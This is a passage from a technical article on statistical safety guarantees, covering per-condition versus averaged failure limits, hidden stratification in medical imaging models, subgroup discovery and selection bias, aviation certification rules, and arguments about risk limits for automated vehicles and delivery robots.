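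Marginal coverage also averages over the calibration data, while a scenario bound holds with confidence 1 − β for the data drawn. Suppose many teams each calibrate a 95% interval on 99 cases, so that q is the 95th smallest error. If the errors have no ties, coverage averaged over the teams is exactly 95%. But about 44% of the teams have true coverage below 95%, and 2.5% of the teams have true coverage below 90%. With only 19 cases each, 13.5% of the teams are below 90%.

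A team can get a guarantee with stated confidence by choosing a more cautious threshold. If it uses the 98th smallest of the 99 errors as the threshold, coverage is at least 95% with about 96% confidence. The same calculation applies to a pass-fail test that allows one failure in 99 runs.

This remedy relies on having separate data for training and calibration. It can fail in full conformal prediction, which uses all the data for both and refits the model for every candidate value. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score for which a sample has zero coverage with probability close to α or higher. A 95% marginal guarantee can therefore hold even when about one sample in twenty produces prediction sets that always miss the true value.

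Both theories can handle a finite list of named groups, and the number of groups matters only when the team wants joint confidence. For average coverage, the threshold for ice is the same whether the list has four groups or forty. For 95% confidence that coverage is at least 95% in each of ten groups, the team has to divide β by ten, and 99 cases per group are then too few even if it uses the largest error as the threshold. It needs 104, which is also the number of failure-free runs needed to certify that a controller's failure rate is at most 5% in each of ten conditions.

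## Regions that nobody named in advance

Per-condition certificates cover only the conditions on the list. A delivery robot can pass its tests on dry ground, in rain, with heavy loads and on ice, and still fall whenever it meets wet leaves on a slope at dusk. If nobody thought to test that combination separately, its only guarantee is the weak limit ε/w_k from the averaged bound. To do better, a team can search its results for regions where failures are concentrated, or use bounds that cover many regions at once.

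### Hidden stratification in medical images

Much of the work on this problem comes from medicine. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named it hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unrecognised subsets of cases that can affect a model's performance. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually different tumours, and a good average can hide poor results on one of them. The researchers tried three ways of finding such subsets and saw performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important ones.

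In schema completion, an expert writes a fuller list of subclasses and labels the test images accordingly. A model for hip fractures detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones. It missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures in general. On MURA, a collection of bone and joint x-rays, the AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random abnormal case above a random normal one) was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Schema completion can't find a subclass that the expert leaves off the list.

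In error auditing, a person looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist did this for a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public set of chest x-rays. Many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors use to treat the condition. The model's AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC of 0.87 mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated.

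The remaining approach, algorithmic measurement, uses a program to cluster the images and then compares error rates between clusters. On the chest x-rays, drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would probably have noticed the difference. On MURA, the proportions of the important subclasses hardly differed between clusters.

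Hospitals still face the problem. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, lists it among the main reasons systems with excellent headline figures fail on rare or aggressive variants.

### What automatic discovery finds and misses

Clustering has improved since 2019. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested a simplified version of the Domino method. A general-purpose image model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the method adds the predictions of the classifier under test. It then sorts the images into 15 groups, so that images in the same group look alike and get similar predictions. It doesn't need the true diagnoses, so it can also assign new images to groups.

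Bissoto and colleagues checked the method against a known answer by adding two artificial marks to chest x-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. Both were more common in images of patients with an enlarged heart, so a classifier could use them as a shortcut. An analyst who knew only about the lines would have missed the much larger accuracy gaps that the tags caused. The groups that the method discovered revealed those gaps, even though it had no information about either mark.

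On real chest x-rays, the method found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while accuracy in most groups was around 90%. On skin lesions, it found a group of 738 images with 5% accuracy. Only 17 of these lesions were malignant, so nearly all the errors must have been false alarms. The groups didn't match patients' sex, age or ethnicity. In the skin data they did match visual features such as colour and size, but sorting the images by those features alone didn't reveal the gaps. A team may therefore find a failing region that it can't describe in words, but it can still act on the finding because the program can recognise the region in new images.

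Real data can't show which failing groups the method missed, because nobody knows the full list. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, compared several discovery methods on four image collections with known failing groups, such as land birds photographed against water. For each known group, they took the discovered cluster that matched it best. These are the results for the original version of Domino on ordinary neural networks:

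| Image collection | Ten most typical members that belong to the known group | All members that belong to it |
|---|---|---|
| Birds on the wrong background | 53% | 5% |
| Faces | 61% | 49% |
| Cats and dogs | 75% | 58% |
| Sums of handwritten digits | 44% | 14% |

In the bird collection, a person looking at the cluster's most typical images might well guess the problem. But 95% of the cluster's images came from outside the known group, so the cluster's overall failure rate would be a poor estimate of that group's failure rate.

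Konforti and colleagues' own method did considerably better, with 78% to 100% in the first column and 66% to 95% in the second. Part of the advantage may come from clustering only misclassified images. The method also needs a model that first predicts human-readable concepts, and the concepts it received included the bird's background and the colour of the digits. Someone had therefore already named the attributes that define each failing region, though not their combination.

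### Choosing a region after seeing the results

A search through many regions creates a statistical problem even if it works perfectly. Suppose a team divides its robot's deliveries into 200 regions and runs 100 deliveries in each. Unknown to the team, the true failure rate is 5% in every region, so there is nothing to find. The team then reports the most extreme results, using the ordinary binomial formula at 95% confidence:

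| Region | Typical failures in 100 | Reported bound | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking | 0 | At most 3.0% | 5% |
| Worst-looking | 12 | At least 7.1% | 5% |

Both bounds are false. The formula achieves its stated confidence level for a region chosen beforehand. The upper bound for such a region is below the true failure rate of 5% only if the region has at most one failure, which has a probability of 3.7%. Among 200 regions, about seven will have a false upper bound, and the region with the fewest observed failures will be one of them more than 99.9% of the time.

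For the worst-looking region, the ordinary upper bound is conservative, but the observed failure rate of 12% is more than twice the true rate. If a team tries to fix the region and the repair does nothing, the next 100 deliveries there will have about five failures on average, and the team will probably wrongly conclude that the repair worked.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, checked whether any of 34 properties of questions from a public benchmark went with a higher or lower error rate in a language model. In the data used for the search, questions dense with names had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than the others, but in separate data the difference was 5 points. A program that searches for combinations of properties also found a group of questions with a 93% error rate, compared with 51% overall. They couldn't confirm any of the properties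 they tested on this benchmark.

The errors may still have been unevenly spread. In simulations with samples of similar size, their procedure confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be roughly 36 to 47 points for the procedure to confirm it 80% of the time. A small test can easily produce false regions as well as miss real ones.

### Testing the chosen region again

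The simplest remedy is to draw fresh samples from the chosen region and calculate the bound from those alone. The team can search as thoroughly as it likes, because the new samples played no part in the search. To certify a 1% limit with 95% confidence, it needs 299 new deliveries without a failure, whether it searched 200 regions or a million. If the region fails the test and the team moves on to another, it has to divide β between the two tests.

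This takes little extra work in a simulator. With a fixed set of recorded data, the team has to hold some back, which leaves less for the search. *Chiseling* (2025) describes a method that wastes less data. It relies on the fact that a region stays valid for inference if only data outside it influenced its boundary. Suppose a team begins with all deliveries below 5°C and looks only at results from warmer ones. If these suggest that the high failure rate starts at lower temperatures, the team can shrink the region to below 2°C, look at the deliveries it has just excluded, and perhaps shrink the region again. The team can use the results still inside the region for an ordinary binomial bound because it has never looked at them.

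Other methods reuse the same data and correct for having chosen the subgroup from it. Clinical researchers need them because they can't easily repeat a trial for the patients who seemed to benefit most. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025) calls the exaggeration of the best subgroup's result the winner's curse, and calculates an interval that accounts for how that subgroup was selected. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) perturbs the estimates for all candidate subgroups together to work out how much selection distorts the winner's estimate. These corrections use large-sample approximations, which are risky for a controller with only a handful of failures.

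Using the same data to choose a subgroup and to estimate the effect in it sometimes does little harm. In the simulations of *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025), one simple regression method used the same 1,000 people for both steps and still gave conservative intervals. A team can rely on this only if it knows that its own problem is similar.

### Bounds for a whole family of regions

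Fresh data only help with the regions that the team decides to test again. The team can instead fix a family of regions beforehand and calculate bounds that all hold at once with confidence 1 − β. It can then pick any region in the family after seeing the results, because that region's bound was already valid.

For a short list of regions, dividing β by the number of regions is enough. In the example with 200 regions, this raises the upper bound for a region with no failures in 100 deliveries from 3.0% to 8.0%, and the 8.0% bound is valid. To certify a 1% limit, each region needs 826 deliveries without a failure, or 165,200 in total if the regions don't overlap.

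A family can even be infinite, such as all temperature ranges. The bounds depend on the logarithm of the number of different groups of samples its regions can pick out. If 20,000 deliveries all have different temperatures, the ranges can pick out only about 200 million different groups. The logarithm of that number is 19, compared with 5.3 for a list of 200 regions. For richer families, the VC dimension limits how fast the number of groups can grow as samples are added.

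Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, prove a bound of this kind. For every region in the family, the gap between the observed and true failure rates shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples in that region, so the bound is looser for rarer regions. If a region has no failures, the gap shrinks faster, as one over the number of samples. However, the constants are large enough that, for the list of 200 regions, the theorem would require more than 25,000 failure-free deliveries in a region to establish a 1% limit, instead of 826.

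In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), Cherian and Candès get tighter bounds by using the data to estimate how large the errors are. They repeatedly resample the data (the bootstrap) and each time record the largest error over all regions, after scaling the errors so that tiny regions don't dominate. The 95th percentile of these largest errors sets the margin for every region.

One example used 4,000 data points and prediction intervals designed to cover the truth 90% of the time. The analysis covered 1,275 overlapping ranges of the input, which ran from 0 to 5. With 95% confidence, no range of length 1 had coverage below 80.2%, and no range of length 2 below 83.0%. The guarantee holds only approximately in finite samples. It is also poorly suited to very safe controllers, because if the record contains no failures, every resample also contains none and the calculated margin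 is zero.

### Multi-group learning

Tosh and Hsu also use these bounds to design better predictors. In multi-group learning, the designer has a set of simple rules and a family of groups, which may overlap. The designer tries to build one predictor that does nearly as well in every group as the best single rule for that group.

Their simplest algorithm, called PREPEND, can be applied to the robot if the rules are gaits:

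1. Start with the gait that has the lowest failure rate over all the samples.
2. Search for a group in which some other gait would beat the current choice by more than a set margin.
3. If there is one, add the instruction "in this group, use that gait" to the front of the list, where it overrides everything after it.
4. Repeat until no such group is left.

Suppose the robot with V = 0.4% and a failure rate of 20% on ice also has a slow gait that fails in 2% of icy deliveries and 0.6% of all others. The algorithm starts with the normal gait because its average failure rate is lower. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the search finds that the slow gait is 18 points better on ice, and the algorithm adds an instruction to use it there. This lowers V to 0.22%. The algorithm then stops because switching gaits would not improve any other group by 5 points.

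The algorithm always stops, even though a new instruction can undo part of an earlier one where groups overlap. Each new instruction lowers the overall failure rate in the samples by at least the group's share times the margin. If every group has a share of at least 1%, the rate falls by at least 0.05 percentage points each time, so a starting rate of 0.4% allows at most eight instructions.

The guarantee is relative to the available gaits, so if the slow gait also failed in 20% of icy deliveries, the algorithm would leave the robot as it was. The team also has to know how each gait would have performed in each sampled delivery, which in practice requires a simulator. The robot, in turn, has to recognise the groups before it chooses a gait.

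The proof for PREPEND requires an impractically large sample. For 200 groups with shares of at least 1%, two gaits, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 40 trillion samples, though far fewer may be enough in practice. The requirement grows with the inverse square of the smallest share. Tosh and Hsu have a more complicated algorithm that chooses randomly among the rules, and its requirement grows only with the inverse of the smallest share. They leave open whether either algorithm can avoid searching through every group, which would take too long for a very large family of groups.

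### The worst average over a given share

Instead of bounding each region separately, a team can estimate the failure rate in the worst region with a share of at least m. For regions defined by recorded attributes, this is the conditional value-at-risk, which was 4.8% for the robot with four conditions at m = 5%. The table gives it for other shares, next to the limit V/m for regions of any kind:

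| Share m | Worst region defined by condition | Worst region of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 40% |
| 2% | 10.5% | 20% |
| 6% | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 1.6% | 2% |
| 100% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

A formula gives the middle column without a search through regions:

worst average = min over c of [c + (1/m) Σ w_k max(v_k − c, 0)]

The best c is the lowest failure rate in the worst region. For m = 2%, that region is half icy deliveries and half heavy-load ones, so c is the heavy-load failure rate of 1%, and the formula gives 1% + (1% × 19%)/2% = 10.5%. The formula still works when the attributes vary continuously and there are infinitely many possible regions.

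A team can also set the highest acceptable failure rate and find the smallest share that satisfies it. Li and colleagues propose this share as a certificate of robustness. With a limit of 5%, the share for this robot is 4.75%, so the robot fails in at most 5% of deliveries in every region that depends only on the four conditions and has at least that share. The team could guarantee this only for shares of 8% or more if it used V alone.

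### Estimating the worst average

Nobody observes the failure rate for an exact combination of attributes, only whether each delivery passes or fails. Li and colleagues therefore split the data in two, train a model on one part to predict the chance of failure from the attributes, and use it to pick out the worst share m of the other part. They average the model's predictions there and correct them by the difference between actual and predicted failures. Then they swap the two parts, repeat the process, and average the results.

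For pass-fail outcomes, the correction replaces the model's predictions almost completely, so the estimate is close to the observed failure rate in the region that the model picked. This amounts to testing a chosen region on fresh data. If the model picks the wrong region, the estimate will on average be too low, because no other region of that size can have a higher failure rate than the true worst one. Li and colleagues' confidence intervals depend on the model's error shrinking quickly enough as the data grow.

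The failure rate in the worst region is harder to estimate precisely when the region's share of deliveries, m, is small, because the error bounds grow in proportion to 1/m. With 10,000 deliveries and m = 1%, the worst region contains only 100 deliveries. Even if the model identifies those 100 correctly, an estimated failure rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

Li and colleagues tried the method on 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between people. For the worst 5% of patients, the four models' prediction error was up to six times the average. Even for these patients, a simple linear model did about as well as the more complicated ones, which is a good reason to prefer it.

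They also compared four models that classify land use in satellite images taken up to 2013. The models had similar accuracy, and DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss. A model based on CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, did better on the worst subpopulations. It was also the most accurate on images from 2016 to 2018, with 56% overall and 38% in Africa, compared with 51% and 31% for DenseNet IRM. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that measuring worst-case performance can provide useful information that the average doesn't.

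The method can't find a region that depends on something nobody recorded, such as the thickness of the ice.

### Where the violations lie

V gives the frequency of violations, while their distribution describes where they occur. For the robot, half of all failures happen on ice, 20% on dry ground, 17.5% in rain and 12.5% with heavy loads. Together with V, the distribution gives the failure rate in any region, named or not:

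failure rate in a region = V × (region's share of failures)/(region's share of deliveries)

For ice this is 0.4% × 50%/1% = 20%. But a good controller produces few failures to learn from. This robot would have only about 20 in 5,000 deliveries from the mixture.

For systems in which a linear forecast feeds a linear program, Birbil and Chi (August 2026) calculate the distribution without sampling. They take a decision the system has already made and ask which input errors would have led to a violation. Their assumptions are strict. The forecast may change the limits in the linear program but not the costs, and the violation rule must be linear. The input errors must follow a normal distribution with known spread and be small enough that the same constraints almost always determine the decision.

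The decision then changes linearly with the input, so the violations all lie on one side of a flat boundary. The violation rate depends only on the distance to that boundary, measured in standard deviations of the input error.

The example is a power grid that meets a forecast demand of 500 megawatts from five generators. The cheapest plan emits 409 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the cap is 428.5 tonnes. The boundary where emissions reach the cap is two standard deviations from the forecast, which gives a violation rate of 2.3%. According to the formulas, in a typical violation the index of electricity load is 0.36 higher than forecast, the index of renewable power is almost unchanged, and emissions exceed the cap by 3.6 tonnes on average. An operator who wants fewer violations should therefore improve the load forecast first.

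The result can be badly wrong if the last assumption fails. Birbil and Chi consider a grid in which the generator that covers extra demand is close to its capacity. When it reaches that capacity, a cleaner one takes over and emissions rise more slowly. The formula still gives 2.3%, but the true rate is 0.8%. If the next generator were dirtier, the formula could instead make the plan look safer than it is.

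All of this concerns errors around a single decision. To describe violations across everything the system might encounter, an analyst would have to combine a separate calculation for each set of constraints that can determine the decision, and the number of sets can grow very quickly with the size of the problem. Birbil and Chi leave this combined calculation, and nonlinear systems, to future work.

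## When a single condition needs its own limit

Aviation authorities already use both averaged limits and separate limits for individual conditions. To get an automatic landing system approved in Europe, a manufacturer has to show that landings rarely go wrong in the usual mixture of conditions, and also when one factor, such as the aircraft's weight, is at its worst. US regulators get a similar result by restricting what manufacturers may average over.

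### The European standard for automatic landing

EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), a standard from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, gives these acceptable probabilities for a landing:

| Event | Average | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown before a point 60 m along the runway | 10^−6 | 10^−5 |
| Touchdown beyond 823 m | 10^−6 | – |
| Touchdown beyond 914 m | – | 10^−5 |
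| Outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centre line | 10^−6 | 10^−5 |
| Landing loads above the structural limit | 10^−6 | 10^−5 |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10^−7 | 10^−6 |

The variables include flap setting, centre of gravity, landing weight, wind and guidance signals from the ground. For the "average" column, they all follow their expected distributions. For the "limit" column, the manufacturer holds one at its most adverse value and lets the others vary.

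Suppose 1% of landings are close to the maximum weight. The average limit alone would allow these landings to touch down too early with a probability of 10^−6/0.01 = 10^−4, which is ten times the value in the limit column. The separate limit adds protection only for conditions that make up less than 10% of landings, because above that share the average limit already implies a stricter bound.

Holding one variable at a time at its worst value avoids testing every combination, but each limit is still an average over the other variables. If 1% of landings have an extreme centre of gravity, regardless of weight, then landings that combine it with the maximum weight could touch down too early with a probability of 10^−3 without exceeding the limit for maximum weight.

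For wind, the manufacturer uses the average "factored by the cumulative probability of reported wind", which EASA defines in an appendix, instead of the limit column. The wording could mean multiplying or dividing. Multiplying would make the limit in the worst wind stricter than the average over all winds, so EASA presumably means dividing by the probability of a wind at least that strong. If that probability is 1%, the limit is 10^−4, the same as the average alone would permit, so on this reading the separate limit for wind adds nothing. That may be tolerable because pilots get a wind report before landing and the flight manual can set a maximum wind.

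EASA also allows a particular runway to be assessed against the limit values, which matters to an airline that lands there every day. The averages cover all the runways an aircraft might use, but someone assessing one runway already knows its altitude, its slope and the terrain in front of it. With those fixed and everything else varying, early touchdowns there are allowed to be up to ten times as likely as the fleet average permits.

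Nobody could verify these figures by counting landings, because showing a probability of 10^−5 with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 landings without a failure. Manufacturers instead use simulations and check them against flight tests, typically about 100 landings. If the test team can't find wind at the full limit, EASA may accept four landings in wind of at least 80% of the limit, provided the system has enough margin. The figure for the worst wind can therefore depend on a simulation of the conditions in which real landings are scarcest.

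For head-up display systems, which guide a pilot through the landing, EASA accepts a more direct test when wind is the most critical factor. The manufacturer flies 80 simulated approaches with the limiting wind coming from eight directions, and the pilots may abandon at most 20% of them. This tests robustness rather than establishing a low failure rate, since even 80 flawless approaches would only show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3.7%.

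### Average and specific risk in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses "specific risk" to mean the risk an aircraft faces under certain conditions. FAA (2006) contrasts it with average risk and gives the example of an aircraft that already has an undetected fault.

The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) describes one acceptable way to meet the safety rules for aircraft systems. It limits the average probability of a failure per flight hour over the whole life of an aircraft type, with stricter limits for worse outcomes. The limit is about 10^−5 for a "major" failure, which significantly reduces safety margins; 10^−7 for a "hazardous" failure, which may kill or seriously injure a few people; and 10^−9 for a catastrophic one.

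The FAA doesn't let manufacturers average a risk over a whole flight if it arises only in certain operations or phases of flight. Suppose a combination of faults is catastrophic only during landing and has a probability of 6 × 10^−9 per flight. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, this is 6 × 10^−10 per hour, which would meet the limit of 10^−9. Under the FAA's circular, the manufacturer should divide by one hour regardless of flight length, so the result is 6 × 10^−9 per hour and the design fails.

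Manufacturers also usually have to treat a condition as certain if the aircraft is designed for it. One example is Category III weather, in which visibility is so poor that landing requires special equipment. Suppose 1% of flights meet such weather, and a combination of faults with a probability of 5 × 10^−8 per hour would be catastrophic in it. Multiplying the two gives 5 × 10^−10, but the manufacturer has to use 5 × 10^−8, which is far too high. Treating the condition as certain means setting w_k to 1, which turns w_k v_k ≤ ε into v_k ≤ ε, so the averaged limit becomes a limit for that condition.

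This strictness applies only to some conditions. Manufacturers must treat ordinary icing as certain, but they may assume that only 1% of flights meet a headwind above 25 knots during takeoff or landing. A fault that is catastrophic only in such a headwind is therefore allowed to be a hundred times as likely as if the headwind were treated as certain, provided the fault is independent of the wind.

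FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that the circular accompanies, sets separate limits for hidden faults. It attributes some past accidents and incidents partly to design standards that didn't control these faults well enough. The new requirements apply to catastrophes that take two faults, one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must first show that making the system more fault-tolerant is impractical. The probability that the hidden fault is present may then be at most 1 in 1,000, and the probability of catastrophe once it is present may be at most about 10^−5 per flight hour. The overall limit of 10^−9 still applies, so a design can't use both allowances in full.

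In the circular's worked example, a hidden fault is present with a probability of 10^−5, and a second fault occurs on a 2.5-hour flight with a probability of 5 × 10^−5. The two coincide with a probability of 5 × 10^−10 per flight, which meets the overall limit. The design still fails the separate limit, because an aircraft that already has the hidden fault would be too likely to crash.

These requirements come from a working group that reported to the FAA in 2010. Until then, authorities and manufacturers had negotiated the risk permitted after a hidden fault separately for each design, and the results ranged from 10^−3 to 10^−6. The group recorded seven dissenting opinions on hidden faults. It saw consistency as the main benefit and didn't identify a measurable gain in safety. Aviation therefore shows that separate limits are workable but provides little evidence of how many lives they save.

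### The case for relying on the average

The argument for a single averaged limit has three premises: harms can be summed across conditions, the share of operation in each condition is known, and separate limits can block a system that saves lives overall.

Adding up harms counts a death in fog the same as a death in sunshine. If every violation is equally harmful, the expected harm is proportional to V, so it stays the same when failures move from one condition to another without changing V. But the harm from a violation can depend on the condition. A robot that falls on ice may slide into someone, while one that falls on dry ground may only drop a parcel.

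A defender of averages can answer this by weighting each failure by its severity. Suppose a failure on ice does ten times as much harm as any other. The delivery robot that fails in 20% of icy deliveries does about five times as much expected harm as the one that fails in 0.4% of deliveries in every condition, although both have the same V. A weighted average can therefore distinguish them without a separate limit for ice, but calculating it requires measuring v_k on ice.

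The share of flights that meet each condition is hard to estimate, even in a heavily monitored industry. The FAA circular lists two estimates of how often a flight needs a stall warning. The older one is 1 in 100 flights and the newer one is 4 in a million, a factor of 2,500. The older estimates were the more cautious ones wherever the circular lists both, though, and for strong winds the two differ by no more than a factor of about three. Cautious shares can make an averaged limit safe for the fleet as a whole, but they can still be too low for an airline that flies mostly to windy airports.

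The premise about blocking useful systems is the most persuasive. Suppose human drivers cause 1 death per 100 million miles in clear weather and 5 in fog, and 2% of all miles are in fog. An automated car causes 0.2 deaths in clear weather and 10 in fog. A rule that it must be at least as safe as people in every condition would ban it, even though it would prevent 63% of deaths. These are the expected deaths per trillion miles, with invented figures:

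| Who drives | Deaths in clear weather | Deaths in fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People everywhere | 9,800 | 1,000 | 10,800 |
| The automated car everywhere | 1,960 | 2,000 | 3,960 |
| The automated car in clear weather, people in fog | 1,960 | 1,000 | 2,960 |

The last row is the best reply. A limit for fog doesn't have to ban the car, because the manufacturer can exclude fog from the operational design domain and save another 1,000 lives. But the car must then recognise fog in time and hand over safely to someone who can drive. If it can't, only the first two rows are possible, and enforcing the separate limit results in 6,840 more deaths. A single difficult condition can also delay a whole standard, as with the low-light tests in the US braking rule.

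### The case for separate limits

An average risk can differ widely from the risk a particular person faces. Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, notes that deaths per mile vary by a factor of 3.4 between US states. In a valley with fog on 30% of miles, the automated car above would cause 3.14 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 2.2 for human drivers. Anyone who travels more than about 14% of their miles in fog would be safer with a human driver of average skill.

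The human average also combines safe and dangerous driving. Koopman (2023) points out that the US death rate per mile includes drunk drivers, speeders and people without seat belts. A careful, sober driver could therefore face more risk after switching to a car with a death rate below this average.

Calculating V for each user's own mixture is a good idea, but it requires the failure rate in every condition. Separate limits cap V for every mixture, so they work even when we don't know a user's mixture.

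People can also act on separate figures. A dispatcher who knows that the robot falls in 20% of icy deliveries can keep it indoors when it freezes. Limits are still needed, because the dispatcher is under pressure to deliver and the pedestrian who gets hit never saw the figures. Aviation sets limits even when the crew knows about a fault. Airlines may fly with some equipment out of order, but only if the next most critical failure wouldn't lead to a catastrophe. The FAA also allows manufacturers to count on a crew's response to a fault, but not as a substitute for good design.

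Failures in one condition also tend to happen at the same time. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 deliveries a day in a city where every street is icy on 1% of days. With the robot that has V = 0.4% and is bad on ice, the fleet has about 200 failures on an icy day and about two on any other day. With the robot whose failures are evenly spread, it has about four every day. The total over many years is about the same. A cluster of 200 failures in one day is easier to notice, but this reduces the harm only if someone stops the fleet quickly. If the failures injure people, the later victims may also wait longer for an ambulance, so 200 failures in one day can do more harm than 200 spread over many days.

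When failures cluster in one condition, multiplying average failure rates can understate how often components fail together. Suppose a car has two sensors, each of which fails on 1% of trips. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.01% of trips. But if they fail only in fog, which affects 2% of trips, and each has an independent 50% chance of failing in fog, both fail on 0.5% of trips. An engineer who multiplied the averages would underestimate the risk of both failing by a factor of fifty.

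The remaining argument is about who bears the risk. In the fog example, the automated car prevents 7,840 deaths in clear weather and causes 1,000 more in fog. If the additional victims are mostly pedestrians, they pay for a benefit that goes largely to other people. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call this risk transfer and argue that it can make a car unacceptable even if total risk falls. (Widen is at the University of Miami School of Law.)

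The best objection is that almost every new technology moves some risk from one group to another. A rule against raising anyone's risk would preserve the current distribution of road deaths, which nobody chose for its fairness. And if everyone were equally likely to be out in the fog, each person's risk would fall.

People are rarely exposed equally to each operating condition, and those who live in a foggy valley know they will face more fog than others. A limit for a single condition can permit some increase in risk while ruling out a large one. Koopman and Widen would keep the overall comparison with human drivers, which they call positive risk balance, but they want it made for comparable conditions. They also want protection for vulnerable groups and regulatory limits on risk at a fine-grained level. Koopman (2025) describes the general approach as satisfying several constraints instead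 of optimising total risk.

There is also a practical argument for giving a single condition its own limit. Koopman recounts that in 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its active robotaxi fleet after one of its vehicles was in an injury crash with a fire truck. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that individual stories like this easily overwhelm a statistical claim of net safety, so companies need to address the situations where risk is concentrated. Public reaction is a poor guide to which risks are largest, but a company that ignores a known weak spot may lose permission to operate in easy conditions too.

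The case for separate limits is strongest when some people face the dangerous condition more than others, and when people can avoid it or hand over to something safer. If neither is true, the average deserves more weight, because a strict limit may only take away a system that is better than the alternative.

### Choosing the conditions and their limits

A team can derive a limit from the total risk it is willing to impose on its most exposed user. Let T be that total, w_k the share of condition k for this user, and R the combined contribution of all other conditions. Let h_k be the harm of a failure in condition k relative to an ordinary failure. The total stays below T if

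v_k ≤ (T − R)/(w_k h_k).

For the delivery robot with T = 1%, the limits on ice are:

| Share of ice for this customer | Failures on ice equally harmful | Failures on ice ten times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 0.82% |
| 100% | 1% | 0.1% |

The top row uses the fleet's share of ice. Under its limit, the present robot's 20% failure rate would be acceptable if all failures were equally harmful. For a customer on a shaded hillside with ice on 10% of deliveries, the robot is well over the limit. The choice of limit therefore depends mostly on whose mixture of conditions is used. The formula also treats the failure rates in other conditions as known, so a team that sets several limits together has to divide the allowance among them.

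A common condition may not need its own test. Dry ground makes up 80% of deliveries, so an overall limit of V ≤ 1% already keeps its failure rate at or below 1.25%, which may be good enough. For conditions that do need a test, a looser limit takes fewer trials to test, but that is a poor reason to choose one if the same customers repeatedly encounter the condition.

The boundaries should follow something people can recognise beforehand. "Forecast below 2°C" is a more useful stratum than "friction below 0.15" because a dispatcher can check the forecast but can't measure every pavement. It also helps to separate lasting conditions, such as a particular runway or a steep street, because people there can't count on better conditions next time.

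A condition that nobody can recognise needs a stricter approach. The robot will keep operating on transparent ice because neither it nor the dispatcher knows the ice is there. The FAA takes a sensible approach to hidden faults, which is to eliminate them where practical, for example with a monitor that reveals them, and otherwise to shorten the time they can stay hidden. For the robot, this means trying to add a sensor that detects slipping before deciding what failure rate is acceptable on transparent ice.

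No list of conditions will be complete. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, criticise current industry standards for focusing on specifically identified hazards, when a driverless car has to cope with an open world. A team should therefore keep an averaged limit alongside the separate limits, since it at least restricts the total violations from conditions nobody listed.

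If the system misses its limit in some condition, the right response depends on whether people can avoid that condition. If a parcel can wait until the ice melts, the company should postpone the delivery. If the parcel contains urgent medicine, the company should compare the robot with the best alternative, perhaps a courier on foot, who may also slip. A robot that is already outside when freezing rain begins can't avoid the ice either, so the company needs to know whether walking home or stopping is less dangerous.

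A customer can decline a delivery when it's icy, but someone walking past has no say in it. The limit for injuring passers-by should therefore be stricter than the limit for dropping the parcel, even in the same conditions.
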